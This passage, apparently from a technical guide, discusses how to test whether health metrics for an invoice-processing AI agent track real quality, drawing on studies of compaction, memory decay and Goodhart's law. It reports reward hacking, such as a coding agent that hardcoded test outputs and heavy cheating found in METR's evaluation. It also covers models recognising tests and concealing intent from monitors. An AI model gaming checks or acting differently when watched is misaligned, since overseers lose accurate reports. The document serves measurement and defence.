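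Tests without harmless changes can mislead in another way. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), a metric detected every contradiction, non sequitur and change of topic that the researchers inserted into conversations. But people often change the topic, so an operator who treated this metric as a sign of decline would get many false alarms.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless changes more thoroughly. It evaluated monitors that check whether an agent's written instructions have gone out of date, for example because a web service has moved. The benchmark has 174 invented changes that break the instructions, 107 real ones from software registries and changelogs, and 599 controls. In 49 controls nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting did, and in 250 a value changed without affecting the procedure, such as a version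 number in a comment. Simple checks of every web address and version number had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers' own monitor, which first works out which values the procedure depends on, raised no false alarms on the 599 controls and detected 76% of the harmful changes with the best model tested. The study is about outdated instructions rather than bad decisions, but operators could copy its design.

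### Rules that disappear from a summary

The damage done to test a metric should resemble what happens to agents in use, even though removing checks from the instructions is convenient. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long-running agent nears that limit, its harness usually has a model summarise the older history and then discards the original, a process called compaction.

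In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their history is summarised. In each run, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, did a long stretch of unrelated work and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models ever broke a rule. After one summary, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The study's 1,323 runs cover seven conditions, including attacks and defences, so the 30% comes from 189 runs, or 27 per model.

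There is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without them, and in none when he put them back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar comparison across five models. They crossed their boundaries in 87% of runs when the summary left the rules out, but never when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules. The operator can therefore make a well-matched comparison by giving both groups of copies a summary of the same length and leaving a payment rule out of only one group's.

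Experimenters can also adjust the amount of damage. As Chen cut the length allowed for the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The damage also depends on the type of rule. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own arbitrary rules, but by only 6 points for general safety rules that models tend to follow anyway. Most of an invoice agent's rules are arbitrary in this way, such as asking for a second signature above €5,000.

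In many systems the model writes its own summary, so what to keep is one of its decisions, even if an agent without the rule then decides sensibly on the information it has. A lost rule is also a hard test for a health score. An agent that no longer asks for second signatures does less work and has less reason to hesitate, so it could easily look healthier. Chen didn't measure behavioural signals, so his study doesn't show whether they would have changed.

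### AgingBench and the decline of memory

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, offer a wider choice of treatments. Their benchmark, AgingBench, tests how an agent's memory declines while the model's weights stay the same. They distinguish four causes:

- Compression: details disappear as the agent writes and rewrites its memory.
- Interference: similar records crowd out the right one.
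- Revision: the agent uses an outdated value after a change.
- Maintenance: an operation such as replacing the model removes stored knowledge.

The main tests cover ten memory systems over 50 sessions of generated conversation, about 122,000 tokens. Every fact in the table below appears in the first eight sessions, and the agent answers the same questions about them at ten points from session 8 to session 50. A program marks the answers against a key. Each result is an average over 18 separate histories.

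| Memory and model | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Right at session 50 | Fall since session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in view, GPT-4o-mini | None | 8% | 85 points |
| Full history in view, gpt-6-luna | None | 94% | 6 points |
| Search of the raw history, GPT-4o-mini | None | 58% | 37 points |
| Search of the raw history, gpt-6-luna | None | 62% | 37 points |
| Notebook the model edits, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 19% | 29 points |
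| Notebook the model edits, gpt-6-luna | 9% | 87% | 3 points |
| Running summary plus latest session, GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 7% | 45 points |
| Running summary plus latest session, gpt-6-luna | 97% | 2% | 47 points |

A stronger model helped a great deal when it kept the notebook, but hardly at all when a search engine chose what it saw.

To test maintenance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared the result with a run of the same history without the replacement. The model that answers the questions stayed the same. When GPT-4o-mini replaced gpt-6-luna as the writer of a notebook, the share of stored facts that survived was 18 percentage points lower. When gpt-6-luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, it was 21 points higher. Memories that keep the raw history were unaffected. Results varied widely between histories, but the averages show that an operator can't count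 every model change as damage, because some may improve the memory.

The benchmark separates causes by repairing one stage of the memory at a time. First the agent answers normally, with accuracy $A_1$. Then the researchers hand it the relevant items from its own memory ($A_2$), and finally the relevant passages from the original conversations ($A_3$). Its errors divide into three parts:

$$1 - A_1 = (A_2 - A_1) + (A_3 - A_2) + (1 - A_3)$$

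The first part is failing to find information in memory, the second is failing to store it properly, and the third is failing to use it.

In one case, the agent had to say which bank the user's budget app works with. Six of seven memory systems named the bank used by someone else's app. Three of the six answered correctly when given the relevant items from their own memories, so their search had failed. The other three needed the original conversation, because their memories no longer connected the right bank with the right app. A health score that detects one of these faults may miss the other, even though both produce the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method points to a likely cause but doesn't measure each cause exactly.

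AgingBench also shows why the operator should compare a metric with the measured loss of accuracy rather than with the amount of damage applied. In longer tests of 200 sessions, the agent that searched its raw history was asked about facts that had changed repeatedly. It gave the current value 97% of the time after 6 versions, 96% after 10, 53% after 20 and 32% after 30. A score that didn't move between 6 and 10 versions would be correct, because accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on facts that never changed stayed between 96% and 100%, so the agent hadn't become worse at everything.

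Zhu and colleagues did not test behavioural health metrics, but their results suggest that counting how often their agent admitted ignorance would have missed much of its decline. As the search-based agent running GPT-4o-mini became less accurate, it rarely said that it didn't know and more often gave another person's details. This was partly because the instructions asked for only a name or number. The questions mostly test recall, which is only part of judgement, but an invoice agent that recalls the wrong supplier's bank details will still pay the wrong company.

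### Longer tasks and carried-over errors

Making tasks longer is another way to produce failures, but the results are harder to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent applied a series of operations, such as updating account balances. In the fourth, it used tool calls to follow a hidden chain. Seven of the nine models always completed the two-step chains (the paper's text says eight were at or near the ceiling), but none completed more than a third of the sixteen-step chains.

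A lower success rate on a sixteen-step task than on a two-step one does not show degradation, because the longer task is harder. A more useful comparison keeps the operations the same and changes how much history the agent can see. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by about half with a shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the text. However, shortening the history also removed information that the agent had produced and might have needed. An operator could still shorten the history to test a metric, since this makes an agent worse at the same task.

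Mittal also reports that in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and takes this as a sign that the agent becomes more likely to err. Errors carried over from earlier steps could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent updates a balance 30 times, with a constant 5% chance of making a new mistake at each step. If it never corrects a mistake, the chance that the balance is right after $t$ steps is $0.95^t$. On average, the balance is right 76% of the time in the first ten steps and 27% in the last ten, even though the agent has not become more error-prone. To separate the two explanations, the operator can correct the balance at step 20 and measure how often the agent makes new mistakes after that.

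The paper's projections to other benchmarks are unreliable. Mittal takes an average per-step reliability of 0.61, assumes that success over $H$ steps is $0.61^H$, and reports 0.42 for eight steps. But

$$0.61^8 \approx 0.02$$

The projection of 0.24 for a hundred steps doesn't fit either. A success rate of 0.42 at eight steps implies a reliability of about 0.90 per step, which would give a success rate of about 0.00002 at a hundred steps. Averaging separate projections for each model and task might give figures like these, since a few near-perfect combinations would keep the average up, but the paper describes a single projection from the mean.

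### Quality metrics during a decline

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether quality metrics follow such a decline. He gave three chat models 100-turn conversations that required tracking things like budgets and stock. Every turn had a known right answer, and he kept the difficulty constant. When the models could see the whole conversation, including their own earlier mistakes, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

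Three of the metrics can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Coherence measures whether neighbouring steps of the reasoning contradict each other, consistency whether repeated answers agree, and stability whether repeated attempts use similar wording. Coherence and consistency fell far less than accuracy, and stability rose. A model that has the wrong balance can go on reasoning from it consistently. Şenol also tried standard statistical alarms with thresholds set to limit false alarms, but none gave early warning reliably across the models.

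This is serious evidence against using such metrics on their own, but it has limits. The measurements that need repeated answers were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. A single 100-turn conversation also contains so little data that these alarms can detect only a very large fall, so an operator who pools thousands of invoices might do better. The study didn't test the tool-use signals in the invoice agent's score.

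### Does artificial damage resemble natural decline?

A metric that detects deliberate damage, such as Chen's instruction to the models to write very short summaries, may still miss a natural decline. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries in more realistic software and research tasks, where the agents' work was stored in files and they could read most of it again. Changing how early the harness summarised the history barely affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But when replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 with later ones.

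The rules were not in those files. On a task with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one of them on average, and the tenth had lost about two. But agents had already started to cheat before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, in which summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 instructions. They dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. So the damage Chen studied does occur naturally, although the sessions don't show how much harm it did. An operator can cause realistic damage by removing the rules that the agent's own summaries tend to drop.

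A monitor can also perform worse outside the laboratory. The one built by Fan and colleagues raised no false alarms when they gave it a list of known changes, but when it had to find the changes itself, across 49 real sets of instructions, about 86% of its warnings were correct. Natural faults may also affect only some of an agent's work, as when an Anthropic bug cleared the reasoning in idle sessions, and the average score may then barely change.

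The best reply to the objection is to use several very different kinds of damage.

| Damage to the invoice agent | How to vary the amount | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out payment rules, as in Chen | Number of rules | A summary of the same length that keeps them |
| Similar suppliers' records fill the memory, as in Zhu and colleagues | Number of records | The same amount of unrelated text |
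| Earlier mistakes stay in the history, as in Şenol | Number of mistakes | The same history with the mistakes corrected |
| A session loses its reasoning, as in Anthropic's bug | Share of sessions | Idle sessions that keep their reasoning |

The operator can set the alarm threshold using three of these and test it on the fourth, then repeat this until each has been the one tested. Score A, which is based on approvals given despite conflicting documents, would probably detect missing checks but not a forgotten second signature. Testing it only on missing checks would not have revealed that weakness.

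The tests should also include ordinary background change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) adds increasingly strong artificial changes to lending data and compares the altered data with untouched data that drifted naturally between 2008 and 2018. The operator could similarly test damaged and undamaged copies of the agent on invoices from a quiet month and from quarter-end, to see whether the score can detect the damage in both periods.

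Declines that later occur naturally can confirm or contradict the experimental results. Whenever held-out tasks or clerks reveal one, the operator checks whether the score had fallen, using the threshold already chosen. If the score detected all of the first five declines, its true detection rate could still be as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). After 20 out of 20, that lower limit would be 83%. Few companies will ever record 20 natural declines in one agent, so most of the evidence will have to come from declines caused deliberately.

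## Metrics that an agent can learn to satisfy

A health score that passes every test on deliberately damaged copies of an agent can still mislead the operator once somebody tries to raise it, because those tests never rewarded the copies for a high score. For example, Score A is based on approvals given despite conflicting documents, so an agent that escalated every invoice would get a perfect score while leaving all the work to the clerks.

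### Four ways a score becomes a target

The most direct way for an agent to learn to satisfy a metric is through training on the score, in which developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they reward the invoice agent for repeating itself less, it gets the same reward for skipping necessary re-reading as for stopping pointless loops.

Showing the agent its score can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose the operator adds the latest score to the agent's instructions every week, along with the behaviour that lowered it. A capable model will probably treat "repeated look-ups lowered your score" as a request to look things up only once.

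An agent can also learn through its memory to raise its score, even if it never sees the score. Suppose the harness saves the ten highest-scoring runs as examples for later runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that agents tend to follow the examples they retrieve, so habits that raise the score can spread to later runs.

Finally, operators make the score a target when they use it to choose between prompts, models or versions of an agent. An operator might write 20 versions of the invoice agent's instructions, run each for a week and keep the one with the highest score. The operator would tend to keep a version whose score overstated the quality of its judgement, even if the agent had no intent and learned nothing. Selection is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary good management, and it happens even in companies that never train a model.

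### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising for a metric can stop it from tracking the goal. Several can happen at once.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because the highest scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

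In extremal Goodhart, an extreme value of the metric comes from unusual conditions in which the metric no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. Suppose the invoice agent normally makes between 6 and 20 look-ups. Within that range, shorter runs may go with better decisions, because a confused agent keeps searching. A run with no look-ups would be the shortest, but the agent would be guessing.

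Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades without improving their learning. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without saving lives are a more serious case.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals from the people who set the metric exploits it. According to a well-known but doubtful story, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. If an outside firm supplies the invoice agent and earns a bonus for a high health score, it has a reason to log fewer of the agent's repeated calls.

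### Choosing the best of 20 versions

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose the 20 versions of the invoice agent differ in quality, and the health score correlates at 0.6 with quality across versions. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. The highest of 20 random scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If $M$ is the score, $G$ the quality and $\rho$ their correlation, the expected quality of a version with score $m$ is

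$$E[G \mid M = m] = \rho m = 0.6 \times 1.87 \approx 1.12$$

So the winner's quality is about 1.12 standard deviations above average, although its score is 1.87 above. If the versions average 88% correct decisions with a standard deviation of two points, the operator should expect about 90.2% from the winner. Taking the score at face value would give 91.7%.

Choosing by the score was still worthwhile, since a version picked at random would have averaged 88%. The winning score is not a reliable estimate of the winner's quality, but the operator can get one by testing the winner on new held-out tasks.

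Selection also makes the score less informative about the versions that remain. If the operator started with many versions and kept only the top fifth by score, the correlation between score and quality would be about 0.33 among those kept, down from 0.6 among all versions. The remaining versions all have high scores, so most of their differences in quality come from things the score doesn't measure. A company that has chosen its agents by health score for a year may therefore learn little from the score about which of them is best.

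### When a higher score means lower quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that independent, normally distributed noise can't by itself make quality fall as the score rises. A fall in quality requires another cause, such as a rare flaw that produces a very high score.

Suppose one version in 100 approves invoices without opening any documents. It never repeats itself, uses little effort and sounds confident, so it always gets a higher health score than the ordinary versions, but its quality is three standard deviations below their average. The table shows what happens as the operator tries more versions and keeps the highest scorer.

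| Versions tried (invented example) | Expected quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed version wins | Expected quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 18% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 39% | −0.37 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 63% | −1.35 |

Trying ten versions helps, but trying 100 leaves the operator worse off than picking one at random. The flaw was too rare to affect the correlation much in an ordinary sample, so a validation study could easily have missed it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

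Quality can also fall without noise or rare flaws, because the agent has limited resources. Suppose the invoice agent can make 12 tool calls per invoice. A careful comparison of a document takes two calls and a glance takes one. Only comparisons catch errors, but the metric counts both as "a document consulted". At first the agent does more of both, until it makes four comparisons and four glances. That uses all 12 calls and gives a score of 8. The agent can now raise its score only by replacing comparisons with glances, two for each comparison. When it reaches 12 glances, its score is 12 and it catches no errors.

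*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why quality often rises before it falls. It represents each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and the metric and the true goal are directions in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the metric's direction also helps the goal at first. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lead away from the goal.

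The tests used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. Each experiment optimised the agent on an imperfect reward with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that such drops can happen in simple settings where the agent doesn't know it is being measured. The 19.3% figure is not an estimate of how often a health score would backfire, because the rewards were random and a drop of any size counted.

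Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. It prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle between the metric and the goal. Estimating that limit takes some measurement of the goal itself, so an operator without any graded invoices couldn't use the rule.

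### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known evidence from language models is an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model to score well with it. Measuring the resulting damage with human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised against each proxy, and measured the gold score.

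The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This happened when they trained the language model on the proxy score, and also when they simply generated $n$ answers and kept the one the proxy liked best. For the second method, the gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. $d$ grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.43 for the best of 20 to only 3.16 for the best of 60,000. If the peak came at the best of about 150 answers, choosing the best of 60,000 would still give about two thirds of the maximum gain.

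Larger proxies with more training data did better and were less prone to over-optimisation. This suggests that a health metric is worth improving, even if the improved metric still isn't safe to optimise without limit. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers are unlike any the proxy learned from. They didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

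Later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Correcting for a known weakness may not help much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), adding a correction for answer length to the training objective didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. If the invoice agent learns to game the score by writing short notes, adding a minimum length may only lead it to exploit another weakness.

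### Coding agents and visible tests

The most relevant recent evidence comes from coding agents. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The gap is

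$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

In one run, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, chose the table because it had the higher visible score. An operator who keeps the best-scoring version of an invoice agent selects in the same way, also with no intention of cheating.

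Most gaps had a more ordinary cause. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but accept that this failure wasn't deliberate. A weaker agent could also have a large gap without trying to game the tests. The distinction matters to an operator deciding how to fix the agent, but in both cases the visible score is a poor guide to whether the software works.

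Almost every agent got nearly full marks on the visible tests, so those tests barely distinguished good agents from bad ones. On the hidden tests, less capable models did much worse. The gap between visible and hidden scores also tended to be larger on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

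Giving the agents more time to search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several setups the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Several of the researchers helped to create AIDE, though they report its failures openly. They didn't train any models, so the study is evidence about visible scores and selection, and doesn't show what training on the tests would do.

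### How cheating changed METR's estimate

Held-out tests can become targets too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a method the task ruled out, and detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

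| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for avoiding the task, while counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

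An operator who tests the invoice agent should likewise decide in advance what counts as cheating, and report the results with and without those cases. METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often an agent cheats. If September's test uses new instructions and the agent cheats more than it did in March, the two scores aren't comparable.

METR also warns that if later models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to avoid detection. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning adds to this risk, because it pushes the model to conceal its intentions. Once anyone has trained or selected an agent to avoid alarms, fewer alarms could mean either fewer faults or better concealment, and the operator needs evidence from outside the alarm system to tell which.

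### Agents that recognise a test

An agent could also do well on held-out tasks because it realises that they are a test and takes more care than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of test sessions and 333 of real use, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In all three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best.

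This measures what models can do when asked, which they may not do during ordinary work. The result also depends on which real sessions the researchers use. Every judge rated sessions produced by a Claude model as more like real use, and which model produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real sessions. Li and colleagues corrected for this where they could, but their public samples probably still differ from any company's traffic.

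Some models mention without being asked that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Counting such remarks gives a minimum for how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one and not mention it.

An agent can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and reserves "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. An invoice agent that writes "this may be a test" and then processes the invoice as usual has done no harm.

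Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's report that inhibiting an internal representation of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effects vary in size and direction across models, and cites work that found at most small effects in openly available reasoning models.

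These experiments mostly concern misconduct. They don't show that an agent checks invoices more carefully when it suspects a test, but it may. The operator can check by comparing the agent's accuracy on held-out invoices with a clerk's grades of live invoices of the same difficulty. If the agent gets 92% right in tests and 84% in live work, the test overstates its live accuracy, whatever the reason. The operator can also show a model a mix of test and live trajectories and ask it to sort them. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the test environment is realistic enough, at least to that model.

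### Testing whether a score can be gamed

Before anyone uses a health score to choose or improve agents, the operator can test how well it works when agents are optimised to raise it. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they measured the gap at each step of the search.

The operator copies the invoice agent into a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't pay anyone. At each stage, the operator writes 20 variations of the current instructions, runs the agent with each one on the same practice invoices, and keeps the version with the highest health score. The operator then tests that version on held-out invoices, but never uses the result to decide which version to keep. Several independent searches are better than one, because a single search may miss a flaw. In a control group, the operator keeps a random version at each stage, to show what happens without selection for a high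 score.

| Stage (invented figures) | Health score | Right on held-out invoices | Right in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.78 | 86% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 89% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 91% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 88% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 71% | 86% |

The score was a useful guide for the first two stages, but then it kept rising while accuracy fell by 20 points. The operator could reasonably use it for a small amount of selection but should be suspicious of any agent that scores above about 0.90. If each accuracy figure comes from 400 invoices, its standard error is about 1.5 points at 90% accuracy, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the later fall is too large to be sampling error.

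The test should apply the same kind of pressure as the company's real process, because a metric that resists one kind may not resist another. If developers plan to train on the score, the operator has to train copies of the agent on it. If the agent will see its score or keep its best runs in memory, the copies should too.

A collapse in accuracy proves that the score can be gamed, but accuracy that holds up for five stages is weaker evidence, because a longer search or a more capable model might still find a weakness. In the earlier example with one flawed version in 100, a search through 20 versions would miss the flaw 82% of the time. The operator should record how many versions the search tried and repeat the test after changing the agent's model.

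### Defences and their weaknesses

The simplest defence is to keep the metric out of training and selection. OpenAI did this in several ways with GPT-6 Astra. After training had finished, it built some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. For tests of resistance to harmful requests, it generated half of the hostile prompts with an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI still warns that a test without failures doesn't show that a model will respect every restriction in other settings.

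OpenAI also adjusts some medical test scores for answer length, because longer answers can score higher without being more useful. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on work by clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The model's instructions didn't mention the penalty. This adjustment makes sense, but the adjusted score becomes the target if developers use it to choose the next model.

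Developers can optimise an agent for a metric even if the agent never sees it. For example, a developer who tries new instructions until the dashboard turns green is selecting instructions by their effect on the score. The company could let developers see the agent's errors but not its health score, and have someone else monitor the score.

Hidden tasks help if the operator rotates them, but the new ones have to differ in more than wording. Anthropic said it didn't report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set contained many variations on only three scenarios, and the model's output often identified them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). A set of 50 hidden tasks that reused one forged invoice and changed only the supplier's name would have the same weakness.

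Operators can also make a hidden test's scores misleading by using the test to choose agents. Suppose 20 versions of the invoice agent are equally good, with a true accuracy of 90%, and the operator tests each on its own random sample of 200 held-out invoices. The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the best version will score about four points above average through luck alone. The operator could detect this by testing the winner on a second hidden set used only for that check.

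Blind human audits of randomly chosen live decisions are harder to game, because the agent can't know which decisions a clerk will grade. But an agent trained on those grades may learn to impress the clerk, so the company shouldn't use them as a reward. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. An auditor who checks the underlying documents is harder to fool than one who reads only the agent's explanation.

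The most useful defence is to track the gap between metric and criterion, because it can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. The operator uses past data to predict accuracy from the health score, then compares the prediction with the clerk's grades each month. The gap was six points for the agent that was told never to open the same document twice. With 200 graded decisions the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the operator could detect this gap in one month but would need several months to detect a gap of three points.

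A wider gap can have causes other than gaming. Harder invoices, for example, could lower accuracy without affecting the score, so the operator should check that the gap persists on comparable tasks. Gaming is the most likely explanation if the gap also appears soon after developers start to use the score as a target, and doesn't appear in agents they haven't adjusted.

### Using a score without rewarding it

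A health metric can be useful even if nobody may use it to improve the agent. If the score is low, a clerk can review the week's decisions, or the operator can pause payments above a certain amount. The operator then decides what to change based on the errors the review finds, rather than on the score itself.

Restarting an agent whenever its score is low is riskier, because repeated restarts are also a form of selection. Suppose a company runs many invoice agents and wipes an agent's memory whenever its weekly score sets off the alarm. Some memories make an agent careful, and its extra checking sets off the alarm in 10% of weeks. Others make it hasty, which sets off the alarm in only 2% of weeks. After a restart, one new memory in five turns out hasty. Each week 2% of careful agents become hasty (0.10 × 0.20) and 1.6% of hasty agents become careful (0.02 × 0.80), so the share of hasty agents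 approaches

$$\frac{0.020}{0.020 + 0.016} \approx 56\%$$

The share rises from 20% to about half within a year only because hasty memories last longer. No agent has seen its score or tried to raise it.

Reviewing flagged agents before restarting them reverses the effect. If a clerk examines every flagged agent and the operator restarts only the hasty ones, careful agents keep their memories, and the share of hasty agents falls from 20% to about 9% in a year. If reviews are too expensive, the operator can limit how long selection acts by restarting every agent on a fixed schedule. A full restart every eight weeks would keep the share of hasty agents to about 29% at most.

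Reviews can still create pressure on the people who run the agent. A developer who has to explain every alarm may adjust the agent's instructions until the alarms stop. To block changes that only raise the health score, the company can record each change that follows an alarm and require it to improve results on held-out tasks before it goes live.
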